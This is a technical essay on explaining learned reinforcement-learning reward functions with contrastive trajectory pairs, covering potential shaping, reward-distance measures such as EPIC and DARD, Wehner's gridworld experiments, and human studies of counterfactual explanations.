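A state edit leaves out the walk to the person. Suppose that after B's first move, the agent interacts with the empty cell next to it and earns 0. If an auditor edits the state to put a person in that cell, the reward becomes 10. This isolates the reward for a rescue, but it does not show whether the walk is worthwhile, because the reward is 10 whether the nearest real person is three moves away or thirty.

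### What happens after the window

Comparing the branches over five steps is not enough either. Suppose a run lasts 75 steps, as in the Delft experiments, and the people stay where they are. An agent that stays at the extinguisher can then still collect the 20 points for the rescues later. If it rescues both people first and walks back, it earns 20 + 68 = 88 points. If it stays at the extinguisher for 70 steps and uses the last five for the rescues, it earns 70 + 20 = 90, because it never has to walk back. Without discounting, the best plan therefore begins with branch A, even though B collects 15 more points in the first five steps.

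Discounting can reverse this. With γ = 0.99, rescuing first gives a return of 65.5 and waiting gives 60.1. With γ = 0.999, the value Wehner and colleagues used in training, rescuing first gives 85.2 and waiting gives 86.2, so waiting is better again. The pair looks the same in both cases because average reward does not depend on γ.

What the agent maximises along a branch of L steps is

(discounted rewards in the window) + γᴸ × V(last state)

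where V is the best return available from that state onwards. Without discounting, V is 85 after branch A and 68 after branch B. A CTE leaves this term out, and here it outweighs B's lead.

An auditor could estimate the missing term by letting the trained policy π_θ continue both branches to the end of the run. The search could then compare full returns while the reader still sees only the first few steps. However, the result would depend on how good π_θ is. If π_θ never learned to rescue anyone, a failure of training would look like a flaw in the reward function. Explaining the reward function directly was meant to avoid this confusion.

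### Average against sum

The definition of a CTE allows the two branches to differ in length, so the branch with the higher sum of rewards can have the lower average reward per step. If branch A runs for 25 steps with a sum of 25, and branch B runs for five steps with a sum of 20, A has the higher sum but B has the higher average (4 against 1).

Both comparisons are unfair. The sum gives A 20 extra steps to collect reward. The average treats B as if it could keep earning 4 per step, but nobody is left to rescue.

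Besides the fairness that Wehner wanted, the average has the advantage that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the gap between two trajectories. In runs of fixed length, such a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so a good comparison should not depend on it. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward at every step lowers A's sum to 12.5 and B's to 17.5, which reverses their order. The averages fall to 0.5 and 3.5, but the gap between them is still 3.

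This argument fails when the agent can end the run early, as the cleaning robot does by entering its charger. Adding 3 to every reward would make each ordinary move worth 2, and with γ = 0.9 the robot would do better to drive around for ever than to recharge. The robot's two routes also show that comparing average rewards can give the wrong answer. Both routes end at the charger, so no rewards follow. The route through the water earns −5 and 10, which sum to 5 and average 2.5. The detour earns −1, −1, −1 and 10, which sum to 7 and average 1.75. The detour has the higher sum and is the better route for γ = 0.9. The water route has the higher average and is the better route for γ = 0.5, but that match is a coincidence.

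The discounted return approaches the sum as γ approaches 1, so for complete runs the sum is a good guide when γ is 0.999. It is a poor guide for an agent that discounts heavily. With γ = 0.5, the discounted rewards in the original five steps total 1.94 for branch A and 1.88 for branch B, although the plain sums are 5 and 20.

### Potential shaping

Even a well-chosen window has another problem, which is that reward functions with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if each reward changes as follows:

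R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s' is the state that follows s, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. With γ = 1, the potential works like height on a hill. The agent earns points for climbing and loses the same number for coming down, so a walk that ends where it began gains nothing. Developers often add such terms because frequent small rewards make training easier.

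Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) restate the reason in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Step t adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the discounted return. The next step subtracts γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) again, so after L steps only γᴸΦ(s_L) − Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless run with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, γᴸΦ(s_L) goes to zero, and Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. In a run that ends, this holds only if the potential is the same wherever the run can end.

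A partial trajectory stops before the end of the run, so the potential of its last state still affects its total reward. For example, suppose γ = 1 and the starting state has a potential of 20. In branch A the state never changes, so the potential stays at 20. In branch B the potential falls by 4 with every step and reaches 0 after the second rescue.

| After shaping | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum | Average |
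|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Branch B | −4 | −4 | −4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

B's average was 3 above A's and is now 1 below it. In general, shaping changes A's average minus B's by

(Φ(end of A) − Φ(end of B)) / L

which is 20/5 = 4 here. A reader of the shaped pair would conclude that the function discourages leaving the extinguisher to rescue people. Yet if the potential is 0 at the end of every run, shaping lowers the total for every complete plan by the same 20 points, and the best plan is still the best.

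CTEs average undiscounted rewards, so when γ is below 1 the potentials in the middle of a trajectory do not cancel exactly, and each contributes −(1 − γ)Φ to the sum. With γ = 0.999, these terms lower the sum by only 0.08 for branch A and 0.04 for branch B, so the formula above is a very good approximation in the Delft setting.

How freely a learned reward function can include shaping terms depends on its training data. Michaud and colleagues trained theirs to predict the true reward of each transition, which rules out shaping on the transitions in the data. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), who introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, point out that an algorithm given only optimal behaviour generally cannot distinguish between shaped versions of a reward function. Human comparisons fall between these cases because they can rule out some potentials. Shaping changes the difference between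 two trajectories' total rewards when the trajectories start or end in states with different potentials, and people's choices provide evidence about that difference.

### When the shaping terms cancel

Without discounting, no potential can change the reward difference between two branches that have the same start state, end state and length. The example contains such a pair. In one branch, the agent spends five steps at the extinguisher, makes the rescues and walks back. In the other, it makes the rescues, walks back and then spends five steps at the extinguisher. Both branches take 13 steps and earn 26. The pair correctly shows that, apart from discounting and the end of the run, it does not matter whether the agent goes to the extinguisher before or after the rescues.

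Trajectories must have equal length when they are compared by their averages. Suppose shaping gives the charger a potential 8 lower than the start's. Without discounting, both routes lose 8 points in total, so the detour's sum is still 2 higher. But the average falls from 2.5 to −1.5 for the route through the water, and only from 1.75 to −0.25 for the longer detour. This reverses the order of the averages, even though both routes begin and end in the same places.

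Requiring the branches to meet again would also exclude many of the comparisons an auditor wants. Because the state includes who has been rescued, a branch in which the agent rescues two people cannot end in the same state as one in which it rescues nobody. Deviate and Continue also forces the agent to deviate, which makes the branches even less likely to meet again.

With a state edit, the two transitions start from different states, so the difference in reward includes the potentials of the original state, the edited state and the states that follow them. Suppose the potential is 10 whenever a person is within reach and 0 otherwise. Placing a person beside the agent should raise the reward for interacting from 0 to 10. But the potential falls from 10 to 0 when the agent makes the rescue, so the shaped reward is 10 − 10 = 0, and the edit seems to show that a rescue earns nothing. The potentials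 cancel only in special cases, for example when the potential depends on the agent's position and the edit changes something else.

### Which output did the Delft work explain?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produces two functions that a developer could call the learned reward. Fu and colleagues train a network f to help distinguish expert behaviour from the policy's, and build it from two parts:

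f(s, a, s') = g(s, a) + γh(s') − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb any shaping and leave g free of it. When training fully succeeds, f equals the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

In the constructed example without discounting, which branch scores higher depends on whether the CTE displays g or the advantage. If g has recovered the true reward, it averages 1 for branch A and 4 for branch B. The advantage (leaving aside a bonus for varied behaviour in Fu's method) averages 0 for A, because staying is the best action at that point, and −0.4 for B, because leaving at once lowers the total for the run from 90 to 88. Shaping corrects the comparison here because the potential is V itself, so the sum over the window already accounts for everything the agent can still earn. The window length also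 matters less, since B falls short by 2 points in total after both three and five steps.

Neither the thesis nor the paper mentions f or g. Wehner and colleagues write R_θ as a function of a state and an action, with no next state, and their formula for the average reward uses only the state. This notation suggests g, but one could write f the same way, because the state and action determine the next state in the burning building.

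If R_θ is g, it may still contain shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant in deterministic environments that meet a technical condition, but only if both g and the true reward depend on the state alone. The building is deterministic, and the point for standing at the extinguisher depends only on the state, but the 10 points for a rescue also depend on the action, since the agent has to interact with the right cell. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so a g that takes both as inputs can include its own shaping term.

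Such a shaping term may cause problems outside the original building. A shaped reward that depends on state and action reflects where each action led in that building. Fu and colleagues show that if an action's destination changes, the shaped reward may no longer have the same best policy as the true reward. In their tests, rewards that depended only on the state still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after such changes, while methods that ignored shaping failed. A pair of trajectories that is misleading about incentives in the original building could therefore reveal a real problem in another.

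### Comparing whole reward functions

Researchers trying to measure the distance between two reward functions also had to deal with shaping. Gleave and colleagues wanted to avoid the usual approach of training a policy on the learned function and watching what it does, partly because a mistake in the function may stay hidden until the environment changes, as in the moved puddle example.

Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts each function into a standard form:

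C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', U, S') − R(s, U, S') − γR(S, U, S')]

E stands for an average over random draws of an action U and two states, S and S'. Adding a potential changes R(s, a, s') by γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and the sum of the other terms by the opposite amount, so the standard form stays the same. EPIC calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for functions that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites. Constant shifts and positive rescaling do not change the correlation, so none of the three changes affects EPIC. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this kind of invariance crucial for comparing reward functions directly.

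Wehner and colleagues also use a correlation to test what a proxy model has learned, again because shifts and rescaling do not matter. But they apply it to average rewards without first converting them to a standard form, so shaping can change their score.

EPIC samples S and S' independently, so it includes transitions between states that no single action connects. State edits and trajectory pairs also differ in whether they allow impossible transitions, and Gleave and colleagues chose to include them. A transition that is impossible in the training environment may be possible in deployment, and their measure limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward function, even when the environment's rules change. They add that leaving out impossible transitions at the comparison stage makes this limit tighter. However, *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type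 is "sound", a stricter requirement on how much a small distance must limit the loss.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, made the opposite choice. If a home robot has never teleported across a room, a learned function's reward for doing so is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC mixes such values into its result. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw the random states:

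C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', U, S'') − R(s, U, S') − γR(S', U, S'')]

S' is now a state that can follow s, and S'' is one that can follow s'. Shaping still cancels. The transition in the last term may not be feasible, because S'' can follow s' but not necessarily S'. On a grid where agents move one cell at a time, that transition can jump up to three cells, but not across the whole building.

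DARD was significantly better than the baselines at predicting how well policies trained on learned rewards would perform in two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robot arm. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD when the environment is unlikely to change between training and use. An auditor who expects it to change has more reason to use EPIC.

Both distances need a second reward function for comparison and return a single number, so neither can replace an explanation. But they could reduce how many learned functions need explaining. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned functions that are close to each other and inspecting one from each group, since the limit on lost return gives some assurance about the others.

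### Simplifying the function first

An auditor could also remove shaping before generating any pairs. Wehner's thesis describes how Jenner and Gleave tried to make a learned reward function easier to read by changing its potential, which leaves the best policy the same. They looked for versions with fewer non-zero rewards and fewer distinct values, and these were sometimes easier to understand.

In the constructed example, this could turn branch B's rewards of −4, −4, −4, 6 and 6 back into 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. A reader would then see immediately that the function rewards rescues. The published procedure for CTEs has no such step, so the averages include whatever potential the training happened to produce.

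A sparse reward, though, puts all the reward for B at the moment of the rescues, so a pair that stops after three steps shows only zeros for the walk. An auditor who wants to use such short pairs may do better to add shaping, with an estimate of V as the potential. The auditor would then have to check that estimate too, because an error in it would look like a flaw in the reward function.

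## The gridworld experiments with trajectory pairs

Wehner tested trajectory pairs by measuring how well a neural network trained on them could predict the learned reward. The experiments date from 2023, and Wehner and colleagues presented them in 2024 at a workshop alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The experiments cover one environment and one learned reward function and do not include a user study.

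### The building and its learned reward

The environment, Emergency, is the burning building mentioned in earlier sections. It is a 6 × 6 grid with an agent, seven people to rescue, obstacles, and a fire extinguisher in the bottom-right corner. The agent, people and obstacles start each 75-step run in random positions. The agent earns 10 points for each rescue and 1 point for each step on the extinguisher's cell. Rescuing everyone is worth 70 points and spending a whole run at the extinguisher is worth about the same, so a good learned reward function has to capture both sources of reward.

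The demonstrations were 1,000 recorded runs of an expert policy that Wehner trained on the true reward. Wehner then used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to fit R_θ to these runs. This second training step also produced the policy π_θ.

The original trajectories came from another 1,000 runs, this time by π_θ. For each run, the tree search MCTO, the simpler Deviate and Continue (DaC), and the random baseline each made one pair.

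### A network in place of a reader

Wehner counts an explanation as informative if it helps the reader predict the rewards that R_θ gives to unseen behaviour. A proxy model, a neural network with four layers, stands in for the reader. It receives 46 handcrafted features of each trajectory instead of the grid itself. These include the number of people rescued, the number of steps at the extinguisher, the average distance to the nearest person, and how often the agent stood beside someone without rescuing them.

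The network learns two tasks from each pair. In the single task it predicts the average reward of each trajectory, and in the contrastive task it predicts the difference between the two averages. Suppose R_θ gives the original trajectory an average of 2 and the alternative an average of 5. If the network predicts 3 and 4, its squared errors on the single task sum to 1 + 1 = 2. If it predicts a difference of 1 when the true difference is 3, its squared error on the contrastive task is 4. The shared layers learn from a weighted sum in which the contrastive error counts three times as much, so the total here is 3 × 4 + 2 = 14.

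Wehner included the contrastive task because people learn from counterfactuals by comparing cases. But the difference between two averages adds no information beyond the averages themselves. Varying the relative weight of the tasks from one-eighth to about 40 had no clear effect on the results.

Each network was trained on 800 pairs from one method, then tested separately on the 200 remaining pairs from that method and on the 600 remaining pairs from all three methods combined. Its score in each test is the Pearson correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

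### Good predictions that transferred poorly

The network reached a correlation of at least 0.95 in both tasks when tested on unseen pairs from the same method as its training data. This held for every method. Its scores were much lower on the combined test.

| Training pairs from | Difference between averages | Average of each trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| MCTO | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DaC | 0.53 | 0.51 |
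| Random baseline | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The drop is large, but at least one of the figures for its size is wrong. Wehner reports that the random baseline's correlation fell by 0.79 on the single task, which would put its earlier correlation at 1.10, above the maximum possible value of 1.

A correlation of 0.60 means that the predictions account for 36% of the variance in the rewards. If the true and predicted differences followed a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the network would pick the trajectory with the higher reward about 70% of the time at a correlation of 0.59, and about 55% of the time at 0.15.

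Wehner suggests several reasons why no score exceeded 0.60. The network may have needed more examples, or the features may have left out details that affect the reward. R_θ is also noisy and often gives different rewards to situations that look alike. The pairs may not cover enough situations.

The same-method tests point to the last of these. With the same features, the same noisy function and only 800 examples, a network could predict any of the three kinds of pair if it had trained on that kind, and it had trouble only with the other kinds. MCTO and DaC began their pairs at about step 21 on average, when more people still needed rescuing and rewards varied more. The random baseline began at about step 43, so a reader who saw only MCTO's pairs would learn little about the later part of a run.

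The combined test probably overstates how well the knowledge transfers, because a third of its pairs come from the same method as the training data. It also favours MCTO and DaC over the baseline, because their weights for the six quality criteria were the best of 30 sets in an earlier test of informativeness, and the baseline has no such weights. Still, the large gap between 0.59 and 0.15 supports the conclusion that a network learns more from pairs chosen for quality than from random ones.

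### Quality, time and length

A separate experiment measured how well each method optimises the quality value, the weighted sum of the six criteria. Each method made 1,000 pairs, each with new random weights between 0 and 1. A method that scored the maximum on every criterion would have an average quality value of 3.

| | MCTO | DaC | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality value | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.1 |
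| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |

The differences in quality are statistically significant. At these speeds, generating 1,000 pairs would take about four hours with MCTO, an hour and a half with DaC, and 40 seconds with the random baseline. MCTO's lead came mostly from realisticness, the criterion that favours alternatives with a higher reward than the original. DaC did slightly better on validity and state importance.

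Wehner acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to DaC because MCTO searches far more alternatives. The random baseline is at an even greater disadvantage because it makes one attempt, while DaC keeps the best of 70. Tests of DaC's settings suggest that this selection matters more than the way DaC builds its alternatives. Versions with one, two and three forced deviations scored 1.339, 1.334 and 1.346. In a version with one deviation, following the policy afterwards scored 1.347 and taking random actions scored 1.351. None of these differences is significant. A baseline that kept the best of 70 random attempts might therefore come close to DaC, but the experiments did not include one.

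MCTO's settings also made little difference, except for the number of starting states. Trying more starting states steadily improved the quality value, with diminishing returns, and increased the computing time proportionally. Guiding the search with early estimates of quality raised the time per pair from 23 to 61 seconds without improving the result.

The lengths in the table weaken one of the main arguments for using trajectories, that they show plans with several steps. The pairs from the best-scoring method average fewer than three steps, so they can show the agent rescuing someone nearby but usually not crossing the building to reach someone.

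The pairs may be even shorter than reported. With DaC's settings, alternatives should average 3.8 moves. The random baseline stops with probability 0.15 after each move, so its alternatives should average about 6.7 moves. Both reported lengths are roughly one higher, which suggests that the count includes the starting state. If it does, MCTO's alternatives contained fewer than two moves on average.

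These lengths are for pairs made with random weights. The pairs behind the correlation of 0.60 used other weights, and Wehner and colleagues do not report how long those pairs are. The weights they list put a slightly larger share than average on sparsity, which rewards short trajectories, so there is little reason to expect those pairs to be much longer.

### Which criteria made pairs informative

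To find out which criteria matter, Wehner drew 30 random sets of weights, used MCTO to make 1,000 pairs with each set, and trained networks on the pairs. The Spearman correlation for each criterion indicates whether sets that gave that criterion more weight tended to rank higher on informativeness.

The weight on validity (the size of the difference in average reward) correlated most strongly with informativeness. The weights on realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance correlated moderately, and the weight on sparsity had almost no correlation or a negative one. With only 30 sets, a rank correlation below about 0.36 could easily be due to chance, so the order of the four moderate correlations is uncertain.

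Wehner and colleagues suggest that larger differences in reward give the network a wider range of values to learn from. This could help any model that learns by regression, but it might not help a person. They make a similar point about sparsity, since a network, unlike a person, can handle dozens of features at once.

The paper's main text and its appendix disagree about whether the best weights depend on the search algorithm. According to the main text, the same set out of 30 produced the most informative pairs for both MCTO and DaC, and Wehner and colleagues speculate from this that the importance of the criteria may not depend on the algorithm. The appendix reports the best and the worst set for each task, which makes four settings, and the algorithms agree in only one of them, the best set for the single task. The weights that the main text prints as the shared optimum are not even from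 that setting. They are MCTO's best weights for the contrastive task, where DaC did best with a different set:

| Best for the contrastive task | Validity | Proximity | Diversity | State importance | Realisticness | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTO | 0.982 | 0.98 | 0.576 | 0.528 | 0.303 | 0.851 |
| DaC | 0.902 | 0.658 | 0.405 | 0.587 | 0.12 | 0.988 |

If two algorithms each picked a set at random in four independent settings, they would agree at least once about 13% of the time. One agreement is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms share priorities, and according to the appendix, they do not converge on the same ones. However, both algorithms put a high weight on validity in all their best sets, which is consistent with the correlations.

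State importance is harder to interpret. Its weight had a moderate positive correlation with informativeness under MCTO, but was above 0.9 in three of the four worst sets. Because the sign in the published formula is in doubt, neither result shows which kind of starting state helps.

Diversity, the criterion meant to prevent repetition, had little influence on which pair DaC chose because the other criteria usually outweighed it. On average, the chosen pair scored higher than only 37% of the other candidates on diversity, compared with 80% on validity and 83% on state importance. Diversity's small influence may have contributed to the poor coverage.

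### A simpler reader reverses the ranking

Wehner repeated the main tests with linear regression in place of the neural network. On the combined test, DaC's pairs were now the most informative in both tasks, followed by MCTO's and then the random ones. The thesis gives correlations between 0.38 and 0.6, while the 2024 paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.4. Realisticness became the most important criterion for MCTO's pairs, ahead of validity.

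The linear model predicted rewards less well, so Wehner and colleagues treat its results as fairly weak evidence against MCTO. The results still show that the best method depends on the learner. They also weaken Wehner and colleagues' argument that a higher quality value generally leads to more informative pairs, because that argument relies on three methods ranking in the same order on both measures, and with the linear model they do not.

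### Flaws seen in the pairs

An auditor wants to find mistakes, but a correlation doesn't measure whether anyone found one, and the thesis offers only informal observations about this. Wehner and a few informal test subjects noticed that R_θ sometimes gave no positive reward for using the extinguisher, although the true reward is 1 per step. They also noticed that R_θ often gave a higher reward when the agent stood on the same cell as a person, even where this brought no apparent benefit. The agent has to stand next to a person to rescue them, so it can't do so from the same cell.

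Wehner suggests correcting such flaws with new demonstrations, for example of an agent making good use of the extinguisher. But either observation could also be a harmless result of potential shaping. A short pair could show the agent gaining reward when it steps onto a person's cell but not losing it when it leaves. To tell a flaw from harmless shaping, an auditor would need longer trajectories or a check on whether π_θ wastes time standing on people.

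The method also requires a trained policy before it can explain anything. Wehner points out that this is a problem in safety-critical settings, where people would want to check a reward function before training an agent on it. The risk is small in a simulator, but a robot that learns in a real building could do damage before anyone sees the first trajectory pair.

Covering the reward function with trajectory pairs would be harder in larger environments. The Emergency environment has only five types of cell, yet 800 pairs left much of the reward function unexplained. Nobody could study 800 pairs, though Wehner expects people to need fewer examples than a network does.

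### The choice of trajectories remains untested

All the experiments compare ways of making trajectory pairs. None, including those in the appendices, compares the pairs with edits to single states, so the decision to use trajectories is supported only by argument. Wehner and colleagues explain that earlier methods for interpreting reward functions did not fit their evaluation.

Early in the project, Wehner built a single-state method. It randomly added or removed objects in a state, then showed the variant whose reward changed most. Wehner found the results useful but repetitive, and did not measure how informative they were. In the thesis, Wehner mentions that a network might be able to learn from such states directly, without the hand-made features.

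Even with that baseline, the existing test could not have shown the main advantage claimed for trajectories. R_θ scores each state and action separately, and the proxy model predicts an average of those scores. Anyone who could predict the reward for each step could therefore predict every average exactly, without knowing which plan earns the most over a whole run. Testing the claim about plans would require a different task, such as predicting which of two long-term strategies a policy trained on R_θ would adopt.

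The experiments also lack a comparison with unpaired trajectories, so they do not show that a shared starting state helps. Wehner proposes a user study that would fill both gaps. One group would see pairs made by MCTO, and another would see either twice as many single trajectories or single states and actions with their rewards. A third group could see heat maps like those of Michaud and colleagues. Participants might predict rewards for new behaviour or look for a flaw that the researchers deliberately put into the reward function.

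## What people learn from seeing alternative trajectories

Wehner's proposed user study would have tested whether people, and not only networks, learn from trajectory pairs. The closest evidence comes from the few experiments in which people watched agents trained on known rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists six works that compare what an agent did with a sequence in which it acted differently.

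Someone who watches the cleaning robot could learn that it will go round the puddle, which is a fact about its policy. They could also learn that its reward function penalises water, or that this penalty is a mistake because the robot is waterproof and the owner wants it to take the short route. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use the term reward alignment for the match between a reward function and what a person wants. People can learn about a policy without learning about the reward function or its alignment. In the RACCER study, for example, participants predicted the agents' actions fairly well but did little better than guessing about their objectives.

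### The action the agent did not take

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2024) comes closest to testing whether trajectories reveal a reward function. Its method, COViz, explains an agent that drives a car on a simulated motorway. At a chosen moment, COViz has the agent take its second-best action and then follow its own policy, for seven steps in all. The viewer sees a video of the actual drive, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have gone instead.

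COViz picks the four moments where the agent's own estimates of future return at the ends of the two branches differ most. This estimate serves as V, the term that a CTE leaves out, but the viewer does not see its value.

Amitai and colleagues trained three agents on hand-written rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. One agent earned 8, 1 and 5 for these, and the others had different priorities. For each agent, participants watched four scenes and then judged which of two behaviors, such as driving fast or changing lanes, the agent's reward weighted more heavily.

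The other kind of explanation was reward decomposition. The agent's network has a separate output for each type of reward, which predicts how much of that reward an action will lead to in future. Participants see these predictions as a bar chart. Some participants saw both the video and the chart. Each of the 115 people in the first study saw one kind of explanation, and each of the 49 in the second saw three.

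| Share of correct answers | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent only | 0.31 | not included |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, combining COViz with the bars was significantly better than using either explanation alone, and the difference between COViz and the bars was not significant. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but it cannot explain the result of the first study.

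The scores for the single explanations are hard to interpret. Guessing between two rewards should give 0.5, and COViz and the bars both scored lower. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, but that could be true only if chance was below 0.5, for example because the questionnaire offered a third answer. In the main text, they report a significant gain over the plain video only for COViz and the bars combined. The studies are therefore weak evidence that an alternative trajectory on its own teaches people what a reward function rewards.

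The gain from combining the bars with the video is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. People who saw only the bars saw them just for the action the agent chose, while the combined version also showed bars for the action it did not take. Some of the improvement may come from these extra bars rather than the video.

Bars can also mislead someone trying to rank rewards, because they show expected totals. Take the agent that earns 8 for a lane change and 5 for each step in the right-most lane, and suppose that on average it makes two lane changes and spends ten steps there. Without discounting, the bars would be 16 and 50, although one lane change earns more than one step in the right-most lane. A video shows how often each event happens, which may be why the two explanations work well together.

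*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, an earlier study with 124 participants and a simple strategy game, also found a benefit from combining explanations. Saliency maps and reward bars together significantly improved people's understanding of an agent, but neither did so alone.

A CTE resembles the combined version of COViz more than the video alone because it gives a number for each branch, although each number is a single average. Reward bars require a reward already divided into named parts, and a reward network trained on demonstrations usually has no such parts.

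Participants did not favour the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. In the first study, satisfaction did not differ significantly between groups, and the group that saw only the plain video had the highest average, 5.4 out of 7, but answered worst. A developer who chose an explanation format based on users' preferences could easily choose a poor one.

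Amitai and colleagues also found that changing one action is often not enough to produce a clearly different trajectory. When they picked moments by the difference in expected return between actions, the agent tended to go straight back to its original path, and the two trajectories looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of different actions, as Deviate and Continue does with its three deviations.

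### Starting the agent somewhere new

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, use "counterfactual" in another sense. They change where the agent starts but not how it chooses its actions. From a random point in a run, the exploration policy mentioned earlier takes the agent to an unusual state, and then the agent's own policy resumes. The viewer sees only what the agent does from there, without the original trajectory for comparison.

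The experiment took place in a gridworld with four connected rooms. Participants watched ten videos of an agent, then answered ten questions about how it would behave when it started in a room where it had not trained. One group saw ordinary runs, and another saw runs that contained critical states, where the policy's choice of action was most certain. The third group saw runs from the new starting points.

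In one task, participants chose which of three videos showed the agent's behaviour. Those who had seen the new starting points were right 36.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for critical states and 4% for ordinary runs. Each group had only ten people, but the advantage was statistically significant. Even so, the best group's accuracy was barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The other groups did worse than guessing, probably because they had seen the agent do well in its own room and one of the wrong videos always showed a success.

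In the other task, participants predicted whether the agent would reach its goal. The three groups scored 69%, 64% and 63%, with no significant difference. Each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

Both tasks are about what the agent will do. A participant could answer every question correctly without knowing what the reward function rewards, since the agents' failures in new rooms came from their training, not from an incorrect reward there. Wehner and colleagues cite this study as evidence that counterfactuals can improve people's understanding of behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The study is thin evidence for that, but the other groups' low scores show how badly viewers can mispredict an agent after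 seeing it only in familiar situations. A CTE has the same weakness when all its original trajectories come from π_θ.

### Telling people the reward directly

Participants in those studies had to draw inferences from behaviour. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah (2021) ask how this compares with telling people about the reward directly. They distinguish explanations that describe a reward function's features and weights from those that show behaviour, such as the best and worst trajectories. They expected descriptions to work better for simple reward functions and demonstrations for complex ones.

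The results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) did not support this. As the number of features rose, people understood the reward less well and reported more mental effort. The two best approaches both described the reward rather than showing behaviour. Giving people the reward function directly still worked at every level of complexity. Grouping features into broader concepts was next best, and also reduced effort when there were many features.

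This counts against trajectories only where the reward function can be described to people. Sanneman and Shah studied linear reward functions, which are weighted sums of features. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to explain a deep network's reward this way, because its features may mean nothing to a person.

In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measured understanding in two ways. In the first, feature ranking, people order features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons shared by the person's ranking and the true ranking, divided by the number of different comparisons that appear in either. For example, if a person ranks three features and gets two of the three comparisons right, the rankings share two comparisons and contain four different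 ones in all, so the score is 0.5.

The second, best demonstration, asks people to carry out the task as well as they can under the reward they have just learned about:

BD = 1 − (R(best) − R(person's)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

If the best possible path earns 10, the worst earns −10 and the person's path earns 5, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. This measure comes closer to testing whether the person understands the incentives, since they have to work out which plan earns the most reward.

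Fifty-one people took part in an experiment with two 5 × 5 grids in which every square had a reward. They saw heat maps that merged the squares into between one and eight regions. Sanneman and colleagues calculated each map's distortion, meaning how badly one could predict the true rewards from it. People did worse when distortion was higher. The correlations were −0.83 and −0.97 for feature ranking on the two grids, and −0.68 and −0.63 for best demonstration. People also reported more effort with more detailed maps on a standard questionnaire, although on one of the grids this could have been due to chance.

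In a second experiment, 47 people had to collect coloured samples along a path, with rewards assigned to the colours. Distortion again correlated with feature ranking (−0.47 and −0.40), but not significantly with best demonstration. Sanneman and colleagues give two likely reasons: some people found the best path by luck, and the heat map was separate from the grid where people planned their path, so using it took an extra step. An earlier statistical analysis in *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) found that measures of this kind fell into two groups, one for features and weights and one for behaviour. This suggests that knowing what a reward function values is separate from knowing what it gives an agent an incentive to do.

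Distortion serves much the same purpose as the prediction error of Wehner's proxy model, but Sanneman and colleagues checked it against results from people, at least for heat maps.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An auditor also has to judge whether a reward function matches what people want. Two recent studies are relevant to this, though neither had participants inspect a reward function.

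In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people notice when an agent gets worse. The agent collected coloured balls in a gridworld with lava, and the 280 participants knew how many points everything was worth. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's actions, and the system then proposed a new policy that matched their corrections more closely. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them.

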